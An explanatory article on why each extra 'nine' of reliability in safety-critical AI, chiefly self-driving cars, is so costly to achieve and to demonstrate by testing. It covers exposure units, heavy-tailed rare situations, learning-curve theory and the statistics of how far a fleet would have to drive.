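# Reliability in safety-critical AI: why the last fractions of a percent take longest

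## What a nine of reliability means and how many nines different tasks demand

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failing over a stated amount of use. Engineers who build very dependable systems often count the nines at the start of the success rate: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold. Web hosting and chip manufacturing have long used this measure. It spread to artificial intelligence (AI) largely through self-driving cars, because a machine-learning system that succeeds 99 times in 100 can still have a failure rate thousands or millions of times too high for a safety-critical task, where a failure can kill or seriously injure someone.

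A failure rate of *f* corresponds to −log₁₀(*f*) nines, which need not be a whole number. A 95% success rate is about 1.3 nines, and 98% is about 1.7.

| Nines | Success rate | Failures per million trials | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 | 1 million |
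| 7 | 99.99999% | 0.1 | 10 million |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 0.01 | 100 million |
| 9 | 99.9999999% | 0.001 | 1 billion |

Each additional nine removes nine out of every ten remaining failures, even though the gain in percentage points keeps shrinking. The step from 90% to 99% adds nine points, while the step from 99.99% to 99.999% adds less than a hundredth of a point. Systems towards the bottom of the table are so hard to test because a million trials would most likely contain no failure at all.

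### A percentage of what?

A success rate has no meaning until someone states what counts as one trial, or exposure unit, which might be a mile, a flight hour, a patient or a task. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) restates that rate as a reliability of 99.9999989% per mile, which is just under eight nines.

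Now take a driver who covers 13,000 miles a year, roughly the American average. At the same death rate, a year of driving carries about a 1 in 7,000 chance of a death, which is not quite four nines. Sixty years of driving carry a chance of about 1 in 120, or two nines. The driver is no worse; only the unit has changed. (These are averages over sober and drunk drivers and over all kinds of road, and they count any death in a crash, whoever caused it. They also include motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall one.)

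It is easy to mix up error rates per mile and per year in conversation. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), an interview with the former leader of Tesla's self-driving work, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years. The two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. At 13,000 miles a year, driving 400,000 miles takes about thirty years.

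Patel then used the figure to make a better point, that heavy use turns a low failure rate into frequent failures. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, makes one serious mistake in the amount of work a person would produce in seven years. Because the agent writes code constantly, it makes that mistake much sooner than seven years. Americans, for example, already drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so more than 30,000 people die annually even at eight nines of reliability per mile.

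### How steps compound

If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failed step ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. For the whole task to reach 99%, each step needs 99.99%. As long as failures are rare, the task's failure rate is roughly the number of steps times the failure rate per step, so with the same reliability per step, a task ten times as long has one fewer nine of reliability, and a task a hundred times as long has two fewer.

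The 37% figure assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody can repair a failed step, and both assumptions often fail in practice. If the only thing that ever goes wrong is an unreadable input file that spoils all 100 steps in one task out of 100, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the task. Repair matters too. Drivers reach eight nines per mile because most lapses do no harm: the driver corrects a drift a moment later, someone else brakes, or the road happens to be empty. If every second were instead a separate chance of a fatal error, a driver at 30 miles per hour, who takes 120 seconds to cover a mile, would need about ten nines per second, and nobody pays attention that well. An AI system gains in the same way when it notices and repairs its own errors, but the errors compound fully if it builds on them without noticing.

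### How bad a failure is

The number of nines depends as much on what counts as a failure as on the exposure unit. Alongside the death rate, Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The same American drivers in the same year therefore had about 5.7 nines per mile against reported crashes, 6.1 against reported injuries and 8 against deaths. Many crashes are never reported to the police, and adding an estimate of those doubles the crash rate to 382 per 100 million miles, or 5.4 nines.

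Crash frequency alone can therefore mislead. An automated car might crash half as often as people do, 95 times per 100 million miles, but make its rare mistakes at full speed without trying to brake, so that one crash in 50 kills someone. It would then cause 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. A safety claim has to give the rate separately for each level of harm, or weight each kind of failure by the harm it causes.

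Some published targets name both the harm and the unit. In spring 2021, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the company wanted the probability of no injury to be above 99.999999% of miles in city driving, as reported in CleanTechnica's *Tesla "trying to get probability of no injury above 99.999999% of miles"*. That is eight nines per mile, or one injury in 100 million miles, which is about the rate at which human drivers kill people. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in the RAND figures, but those figures cover all roads, so the comparison with city driving is loose.

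### Roads, airliners and the office

The human driving record is about where it was in 2013, according to the newest official figures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, estimated 16,750 deaths for January to June 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026). The best comparison is the rate of 1.05 for the first half of 2025, because the first half of a year can run below the full-year figure. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives 36,640 deaths and a rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025. About 2,600 fewer people were killed in 2025 than in 2024, a fall of 6.7%. At constant mileage, that is an improvement of three hundredths of a nine, so a scale of nines can barely show differences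 that people's lives depend on.

The human death rate is what people tolerate from one another rather than a designed requirement, and a regulator could reasonably require a machine to be safer or, for a while, allow it to be less safe. Civil aviation does have a designed requirement. The Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency both expect airliner makers to show that any catastrophic failure condition, roughly one that would destroy the aircraft or kill many of those aboard, is "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one occurrence per billion flight hours. The limits for less severe failures are looser, at about one per ten million hours for hazardous conditions and one per 100,000 for major ones.

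Regulators derived the figure of one per billion flight hours from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted the systems in new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each condition one occurrence per billion hours. The nine-nines requirement therefore applies to a single failure condition, while the requirement for all the aircraft's systems together is about seven nines.

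The figures for driving and airliners are closer when both are measured per hour. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3 million hours, or 6.5 nines per hour. The failure limit for all of an airliner's systems together is only about three times stricter, although one failure there can kill hundreds of people. For software, which does not wear out as a pump or a cable does, regulators prescribe how rigorously the developer must specify, review and test it, and they do not require a failure probability.

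Office work can require very little reliability from an AI system. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to write a routine summary and two minutes to check an AI system's draft. If the draft is bad, they discard it and write their own, which takes twelve minutes in all. With a share *f* of bad drafts, the average time is 2 + 10*f* minutes, so the system saves time as long as fewer than 80% of its drafts are bad. The break-even success rate is therefore 20%, or about a tenth of a nine. Checking also makes the finished summaries more reliable. If one draft in 50 contains an error and the checker catches nine errors in ten, one summary in 500 goes out wrong, which is one nine better than the system alone. This works only if people check properly, which they find hard when errors are rare, and if checking is much quicker than doing the work.

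| Activity | Failure | Rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems, one failure condition | Catastrophe | About 1 per billion flight hours | 9 per hour |
| Airliner systems, all together | Catastrophe | About 1 per 10 million flight hours | 7 per hour |
| Human driving, US, first half of 2026 | Death | 1.02 per 100 million miles | 8 per mile, or 6.5 per hour at 30 mph |
| Human driving, US, 2013 | Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 6.1 per mile |
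| Summary that a person checks (invented example) | Draft thrown away | Up to 4 in 5 | 0.1 per task |

Tasks in the same field can require different levels of reliability. In his interview with Patel, the researcher Andrej Karpathy distinguished casual programming, where someone lets a model write a small program for their own use and can tolerate mistakes, from writing code that runs a real service, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Medical tasks also vary widely, depending on how much harm a miss does and how often clinicians themselves err.

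### The march of nines

The usual account of how much work each added nine takes is called the "march of nines". The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The March of Nines*, describes it as common in high technology for many years. Makers of silicon wafers have struggled to add nines to the purity of their crystals, and web hosting companies boast of five nines of uptime and hope for six. (Three nines allow almost nine hours of outage a year, and five nines about five minutes.) According to what Kelly calls "workplace folklore", each nine takes as much work as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much time and money as going from 90% to 99%. Kelly adds that some technologists think that in certain cases each nine takes ten times as much as the last.

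These are very different claims. If the first nine takes one unit of effort, eight nines take 8 units when every nine requires the same effort, and about 11 million when each requires ten times as much as the last. Kelly offers no measurements that would decide between the claims, and applies the idea loosely. Kelly estimates that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project, has spent about $25 billion so far, and expects the remaining nines to take at least another decade and another $25 billion. At a constant cost per nine, the second $25 billion would follow only if Waymo had as many nines left to achieve as it has already achieved.

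Tesla expressed the idea, without using the phrase, in *Correction to article* (16 December 2015), its reply to a magazine profile of a lone programmer who had built a self-driving car. Tesla wrote that getting a machine-learning system to be 99% correct is "relatively easy", but that getting it to 99.9999%, where it ultimately needs to be, is "vastly more difficult". The company had an obvious interest in arguing that small competitors could not catch up. It also did not specify what counts as one trial. Six nines allow an error every nine hours of driving if a trial is one camera frame at 30 frames a second, but every 33,000 hours if a trial is a mile driven at 30 miles per hour.

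Musk, who has also used the phrase "march of nines" for Tesla's software, made a related distinction in a February 2019 podcast with the investment firm ARK Invest. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk* (2019) quotes his prediction that Tesla's cars would be "feature complete" that year, able to collect a passenger in a car park and drive the whole way without intervention. He warned that this did not mean the system would work with "100 percent certainty" and need no observation. He guessed that people would be able to fall asleep safely at the wheel towards the end of 2020. At that point, Tesla's software was in a limited public test and still needed an attentive driver.

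AI researchers now tend to quote Karpathy's version, from the October 2025 interview. Around 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. The drive was perfect, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close to ready, but learned otherwise while working at Tesla. Karpathy told Patel that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". In about five years, the Tesla team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more to go.

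If every nine takes the same amount of work, that amount of work always removes 90% of the remaining failures, so failures fall exponentially with effort. Progress is then steady, but it seems to stall because people watch the percentage. A system at 99% with a target of eight nines looks almost finished when only a quarter of the work is done. The common explanation for why each nine takes as much work as the last is that the remaining failures come from many different situations, each of them rare.

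Karpathy's account is an expert's recollection, and it is vague about the number of nines. He also doesn't specify a unit of exposure, such as miles or trips. A car that completes nine out of ten ten-mile trips without help fails about once in 95 miles, so a "90%" demonstration may already have two nines per mile. In most of those failures, a driver would take over and there would be no crash. At the pace Karpathy remembers, six more nines would take ten to fifteen years.

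Patel doubted that newer AI would take as long to deploy as self-driving cars had. Patel suggested that much of the time in self-driving went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Large language models already have those abilities, so putting AI into a new field might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but not a ten-year job. Karpathy agreed only in part, saying that the newer models were more general but still fallible and full of gaps, and that nobody yet knew how much they could do without further work. Software engineering also covers more than driving does, and Karpathy called driving just one of the thousands of things that people do.

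## Why each further nine costs so much: the theory of rare situations

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on self-driving car safety, compared two hypothetical test fleets in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), his slides for a NASA workshop. Cars in both fleets meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and each fleet drives a billion miles while engineers fix the problems they find. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise. Each kind occurs about once in 100 million miles, so the engineers see it about ten times, and with luck they fix them all. The second fleet faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. Its cars meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, nearly all of different kinds, so the engineers see only 1% of the kinds. After they fix those, the cars go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

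Both fleets had the same failure rate before testing, but they differed in how often the same failure repeated. Developers can watch for this. If almost every surprise is the first of its kind, testing is still at an early stage. Koopman left open which fleet real cars resemble, titling his picture of the real world "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". In a heavy-tailed distribution, very many situations, each rare, together make up a share too large to ignore.

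### How fast the unseen share shrinks

In Koopman's example, every kind of surprise is equally common. If instead some kinds are much more common than others, and the *k*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*), where *a* is a positive number, the frequencies follow a power law, often called a Zipf distribution. With *a* = 1, the tenth most common kind is a hundredth as common as the first. With *a* = 0.5, it is about a thirtieth as common, so the tail is heavier.

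Suppose also that a system handles every situation it has met at least once and fails at all others. The probability that it has not yet met a situation of frequency *p* after *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). This probability is close to zero when *p* is well above 1/*n* and close to one when *p* is well below it. The system therefore handles roughly those situations that occur more often than once in *n* encounters.

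The situation at rank *K* has a frequency of one in *n* when *K*^(1+*a*) is proportional to *n*, so the system has encountered the situations down to a rank proportional to *n*^(1/(1+*a*)). The situations beyond rank *K* have a combined frequency proportional to 1/*K*^*a*. The failure rate equals the combined frequency of the unseen situations, so it falls as *n*^(−*a*/(1+*a*)).

Each further nine takes 10^(1+1/*a*) times as many encounters. That is 100 times as many when *a* = 1, because the failure rate is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of encounters, and 1,000 times as many when *a* = 0.5, because it is then inversely proportional to the cube root.

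| How common the situations are | Encounters for 1 nine | 2 nines | 3 nines | 4 nines | Cost of a further nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds, equally common | 230 | 460 | 690 | 920 | 230 more |
| 100,000 kinds, equally common | 230,000 | 460,000 | 690,000 | 920,000 | 230,000 more |
| Each half as common as the one before (thin tail) | 14 | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 | 10 times the data |
| Power law, *a* = 1 | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 | 48 million | 100 times the data |
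| Power law, *a* = 0.5 | 830 | 830,000 | 830 million | 830 billion | 1,000 times the data |

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the power-law rule for a learner that only looks up past cases. It also shows that when there are infinitely many different situations, the learner's error cannot stay below roughly 1/*n*, however thin the tail. In that case, ten times the data per nine is about the best the learner can do. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) proves the same power-law rule and traces the formula to earlier work on debugging, assembly and repair, where researchers had found it independently.

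### Loosening the assumptions

The rule assumes that a system always handles a situation correctly after seeing it once, and that nothing it learns from one situation helps with another. Dropping the first assumption barely changes how fast the data requirement grows with each nine. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lets each skill require a minimum number of examples. If that number is 50, every power-law entry in the table grows about 50-fold, but the next nine still takes 100 or 1,000 times as much data as the last.

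Fixes that do not last do more damage, because they limit how reliable a system can become. Novikov considers the case where an encounter with a situation teaches the right response with probability *w* and erases it with probability *u*. The success rate then levels off at *w*/(*w* + *u*), however long training continues. A system that always learns from an encounter with something new, but loses an old lesson in one encounter out of 1,000, would level off at three nines.

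Developers can also choose what to train on instead of training on situations as often as they occur. Novikov gives an example with four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of real use. Ten examples drawn at those rates would leave the system failing about 6.8% of the time. The best mix for ten examples gives the rarest situation 14% of the training and reduces failures to 4.0%. With only five examples, the best mix leaves out the rarest situation, because an example of a more common situation reduces failures more. These calculations count every failure equally, so the best mix changes if the rare situation is the one that kills people. In support of choosing examples, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that adding rare scenarios improves driving models more than adding random ones.

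At its limit, this approach would greatly reduce the number of examples needed for each further nine. A developer who could list all situations in order of frequency and stage each one once would need only ten times as many examples per nine at *a* = 1, and 100 times as many at *a* = 0.5. But the developer would have to think of every situation to list it, and Koopman's slides describe edge cases as "the stuff you didn't think of".

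### When each nine takes the same work

Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work is hard to reconcile with the lower half of the table. Under a power law, the number of nines grows with the logarithm of the data, so equal work adds equal nines only if each unit of work multiplies the data by the same factor, which is 100 at *a* = 1. A young company can manage that for a while by growing its fleet from 10 cars to 1,000 and then to 100,000, but the next step would take 10 million cars.

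Alternatively, each mile could become exponentially more useful. Much of what a fleet records is routine, so software that keeps only the unusual moments saves much of the labelling and training. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public set of difficult driving scenes, contains about 12 hours of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that figure means a share of driving time, finding those 12 hours took at least 40,000 hours of driving. Filtering reduced the data to be labelled and trained on, but cars still had to do all that driving to record it.

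The engineers' work grows too. At *a* = 1, each nine requires the system to handle ten times as many distinct situations as the nine before. If people diagnose and fix each situation by hand, every nine takes ten times as much labour as the last, which is the more pessimistic of the two rules of thumb that Kelly reported. To keep the labour constant, the tools would have to make each engineer ten times as productive with every nine.

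The work per nine can also stay constant without any growth in data if the number of situations is finite and they are about equally common, as the top two rows of the table show. Karpathy described two or three nines of experience, which is too little to distinguish these explanations, though they predict very different amounts of work for later nines.

Koopman's ceiling is harsher than any of the power laws, under which progress slows but never stops. His second fleet makes almost no progress until it has driven about 100 billion miles. It reaches its first nine after 230 billion, about as far as all Americans drive in a month, and each further nine takes another 230 billion. A company that can drive only a billion miles would therefore see almost no improvement. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, also from 2018, Koopman concluded that a simple cycle of driving, failing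 and fixing might never make a car safe enough.

Progress can also stall after a run of easy gains, in a way developers could not have predicted from those gains. Imagine that a fleet again starts with one surprise per million miles, but 99% of its surprises come from 100 common kinds and the remaining 1% from 100,000 rare ones. A billion miles of testing finds nearly all the common kinds, and fixing them adds two nines. The next nine takes 23 trillion miles, because each rare kind turns up only once in 10 trillion miles.

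### The curse of rarity

A neural network can encounter a rare situation in training and still fail to learn from it. During training, an algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates the small change to the network that would improve its performance on each one, and applies the average of those changes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) analyses what happens when very few of the examples are relevant to safety. The changes from the other examples cancel out in the long run, but in any one batch they leave random noise that can overwhelm the useful signal.

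Liu and Feng's theorem quantifies this by comparing the usual average with one that sets the contribution of every irrelevant example to zero. If one example in a million matters, the usual average has at least a million times the variance. Averaging over more data reduces the variance in proportion, so training on everything would take about a million times as many examples to get an equally steady signal. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), the version published in *Nature Communications*, they note that standard remedies for unbalanced data can handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to 1.

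Training only on the examples that matter requires somebody to identify them first. Crashes alone are not enough, as Liu and Feng explain in the preprint, because a network also needs near misses to learn which actions *prevent* a crash. Most of the recording that leads up to a crash may also be ordinary driving. As the car becomes safer, it produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

The number of variables makes the problem harder. Weather, light, road layout and the behaviour of every nearby person all affect what a car should do. Ten variables with ten values each give 10 billion combinations, and driving involves far more than ten variables. Deep learning copes with large spaces by finding regularities in plentiful data, but there isn't plentiful data on dangerous events, so this approach is unavailable where safety depends on it.

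Liu and Feng argue in the 2024 version that rarity itself is the problem and that the shape of the tail is not essential. They are right about training but wrong about how much effort each further nine takes. A single kind of event that happens once in 100 million miles is hard to learn from ordinary driving, even if it is the only danger left. But once engineers know about it, they can stage it on a test track as often as they like, which they cannot do for 100,000 kinds of event they have never seen.

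The theorem also assumes that ordinary driving contributes nothing, on average, to learning about emergencies. Liu and Feng say they chose their conditions to simplify the mathematics and that the conditions hold only approximately. If a network learns from routine traffic how pedestrians move, and this helps when one runs into the road, the curse is weaker than the theorem suggests.

### Heavy tails in learning theory

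Hutter's rule is part of research into why neural networks improve so regularly, and so slowly, as training data grow. An early paper, *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), modelled data as a mixture of many subgroups, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. In a large dataset with a heavy tail, many subgroups appear exactly once. A learner cannot tell whether such an example is an outlier that will never recur or the first example of a subgroup that will, so it has to memorise both to come close to the best possible accuracy.

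Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. With ten classes, the best possible learner is wrong about 15% of the time, and a learner that fails to fit the one-off examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

He also points to experiments with differential privacy, a training method that prevents a network from memorising individual examples. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers, a loss of about 0.4 nines in each case. The method limits more than memorisation, so the tail may not account for all of the loss. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend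 to more typical datasets.

Hutter tested his rule on the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the distinct words occurred only once, and the error curve for a learner that memorises words was close to a power law. The error eventually fell faster than a power law because a book has a finite vocabulary. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he believed it captured a true reason for the curves.

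Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory closer to real networks, in which a network acquires separate skills in order of how often the data require them. It gives the same exponent, *a*/(1+*a*). They tested it on an artificial task made of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with *a* = 0.4. The networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, the more common ones first. The average loss over all 500 still fell smoothly, roughly as predicted, which shows that a smooth overall curve can be made up of hundreds of abrupt steps. In language models, however, most predictions improved gradually over several model sizes, as if each drew on many skills.

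Later tests support part of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the skill model accurately predicts how error falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) recovers the *a*/(1+*a*) rule, after a long initial phase, for classifying artificial data built from smaller parts. For predicting the next item in a sequence, which is how language models train, it finds that the frequencies of the parts do not affect the exponent. Novikov shows that at least two other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a power law in the results does not prove that rare situations caused it.

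Driving models also show diminishing returns from more data. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple camera-based model at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and measured how far its predicted path ended from the human driver's. They estimated that improving on the result from the largest dataset by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. On their fitted curve, even unlimited data would not halve the error of the 16-hour model. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data.

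They then let the models drive in two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic. The distance the models drove before leaving the road stopped improving at about one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. They suggest this is partly because a model that copies human drivers drifts into positions that good human drivers never get into. The model creates these rare situations itself, so more recordings of good driving will not show it how to recover from them.

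The plateau is not universal. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of human driving. As they used more computing power for training, prediction error fell as a power law and driving in simulation improved. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about a fiftieth of the size of the best language model and used correspondingly more data. The team suspects that driving models need the extra examples to learn less common manoeuvres. Neither study measured how often a car would crash, so neither shows how much more data or computing power each further nine of safety would take.

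### Does a system have to see every case?

The main objection to this arithmetic is that people learn to drive without meeting every situation. Liu and Feng point out that learners typically need less than a hundred hours of training, and they list better generalisation and reasoning among the possible ways to overcome the curse. Patel makes a version of the same argument, suggesting that language models already have much of the common sense that early self-driving cars lacked.

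A system that copes with 90% of the situations it has never met fails a tenth as often as the lookup learner, and so gains one nine. Coping with 99% adds two. Without this generalisation, the first of those nines would take 100 times as much data at *a* = 1, and 1,000 times as much at *a* = 0.5. Good generalisation could therefore replace more driving than any fleet could ever do. The benefit shrinks if the rarest situations are also the strangest, because the system will then cope with a smaller share of new situations as they get rarer.

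In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models generalise by giving them 1,000 uncommon scenes they had not trained on. The scenes, collected over two years, included accidents, road closures and bad weather. Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons in words before it acts, averaged 5.1, while two conventional driving models averaged 3.3 and 3.5. Three general-purpose models with no special driving training, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also beat both conventional models, scoring between 3.6 and 4.2. This supports the objection, because broad knowledge was at least as useful as practice at driving.

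However, AutoVLA, another driving model that reasons, scored only 3.1. Most of the averages were between 3 and 5, which indicates mistakes such as ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. Depending on the model, in 50% to 97% of scenes the models did something other than what they had just said they would, and in those scenes the stated action was usually better. When Wagner and colleagues scrambled the reasoning into nonsense, the planned paths changed little. So the better models may be ahead because of something other than their reasoning, such as broader training, and they could improve a good deal by doing what they say they will.

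Other developers are trying to make that connection. *SteerVLA* (2026) splits the job between a high-level model, which draws on general knowledge of images and language, and a low-level model that drives, and reports better results in rare scenarios. None of these experiments measures failure rates close to the low levels that matter for safety. A score on 1,000 difficult scenes can show that one model generalises better than another, but not whether the better model can handle 90% of new situations or 99.99%.

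Koopman recently answered the objection by arguing that new situations are often made of familiar things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. But 1,000 such familiar things can form 166 million combinations of three, and although most need no special handling, nobody knows in advance which ones do.

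Combinations are also where generalisation should help most. A system that can work out the right response from the parts has to learn only 1,000 parts instead of 166 million combinations. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can do some of this, using rare examples they have memorised to handle combinations they have not seen. The disagreement is about how often knowing the parts is enough. In the stop-sign case, the system must also notice where the pole ends and understand why that matters.

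Koopman doubts that machine learning has the common sense for this. Adding training data for a known problem does not always fix it, as Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests, and he expects artificially generated examples to help but not to be enough. He thinks catching enough edge cases is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. This is a judgement from long experience, not a measurement, and it is hard to test because he counts any mistake by an automated car as an edge case unless the equipment is faulty. Under that definition, the claim that edge cases will never run out means only that the cars will never be perfect.

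Koopman is more persuasive on how people handle unfamiliar situations. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see, and driving between the two would have caught the leash. He had no rule for this situation, but he didn't need one because noticing that something was wrong gave him time to work out what it was. A car could do the same by slowing down or asking a remote assistant, but first it has to recognise that it doesn't understand the situation, and Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these cases.

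## Why very low failure rates can hardly be measured by testing

Developers who have fixed almost every problem they know of still have to show that their system is reliable enough. Running it many times and counting the failures works well if it fails once in 100 trials. But the number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate claimed, and for the very low rates required for driving and flying, it can be more than a developer could run before release.

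### The rule of three

If a system succeeds with probability *R* on each trial and the trials are independent, it succeeds on all *n* with probability *R*^*n*. A system that is 99% reliable has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that a system is more than 99% reliable. The chance of passing 299 trials is just under 5%. After 299 successes in a row, statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the system's reliability is above 99%, meaning that either it is or something with a probability below 5% has happened.

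For a confidence level *C*, the tester needs *R*^*n* to equal 1 − *C*, which gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

When the failure rate *f* is small, ln(*R*) is very nearly −*f*, and at 95% confidence ln(1 − *C*) is very nearly −3, so *n* is about 3/*f*. Equivalently, after *n* independent trials without failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three.

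| Reliability claimed | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One failure per billion hours | 3.0 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

Each further nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. Three billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years on a single unit, and more than 800 years with 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day.

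These numbers also apply only if the system never fails during the test, and even a good system can easily miss that condition. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often still has about a one-in-four chance of not passing. Testers can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but the test then needs 473 trials instead of 299.

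### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles of driving it would take to answer three questions about an automated car's safety. The easiest is whether its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula above, the car would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years. (At the latest American death rate, 1.02, the distance would be 294 million miles.) Rates of less serious events are much easier to test. The same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months. For reported crashes, it would need 1.6 million miles without one.

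The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for individual components, and at that level 64 million miles without a fatality would be enough. But a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass that test half the time.

A real car will eventually kill someone, so Kalra and Paddock next asked how far it would have to drive to *estimate* its death rate. The precision of an estimate depends on how many failures the tester has counted. A count that averages *x* typically varies by about √*x*, so the relative error shrinks as 1/√*x*. To estimate the rate to within a fraction *δ* with 95% confidence, the tester needs

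*x* = (1.96/*δ*)² failures, and therefore *n* = *x*/*λ* miles,

where *λ* is the failure rate. For a precision of 20%, *x* is 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars. Better cars are harder to measure, since the tester has to wait longer for the same 96 deaths.

The question the public probably cares about most is whether the car is safer than a human driver. Let *H* be the human death rate and *A* the improvement, so that the car's rate is (1 − *A*)*H*. The test should have a 95% chance of rejecting a car that is no better than people, and an 80% chance, known as the test's power, of recognising one that really is better. Kalra and Paddock's formula then simplifies to

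*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − *A*) / (*A*² *H*),

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 95% and 80%. For a 20% improvement, this gives 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. If the test needs only an even chance of recognising the better car, 5 billion miles are enough.

The *A*² in the denominator makes the required distance grow rapidly as the two rates converge. Over a distance in which human drivers would kill 100 people, a car that is 20% safer would kill about 80, but chance moves that number up or down by about nine. The gap of 20 deaths is only about twice the chance variation. Driving four times as far would quadruple the gap but only double the chance variation. Halving the improvement therefore roughly quadruples the required distance, which reaches 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years, for a 5% improvement.

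Large improvements are much easier to detect. If a car is ten times as safe as human drivers, a test of 435 million miles that allows one death would recognise it about 92% of the time. A whole nine is thus about 25 times cheaper to demonstrate than a 20% improvement, which is only a tenth of a nine. (The formula itself relies on an approximation that needs dozens of failures, so it is too optimistic for large improvements. For a car twice as safe as people, it gives 1.1 billion miles, while an exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion.)

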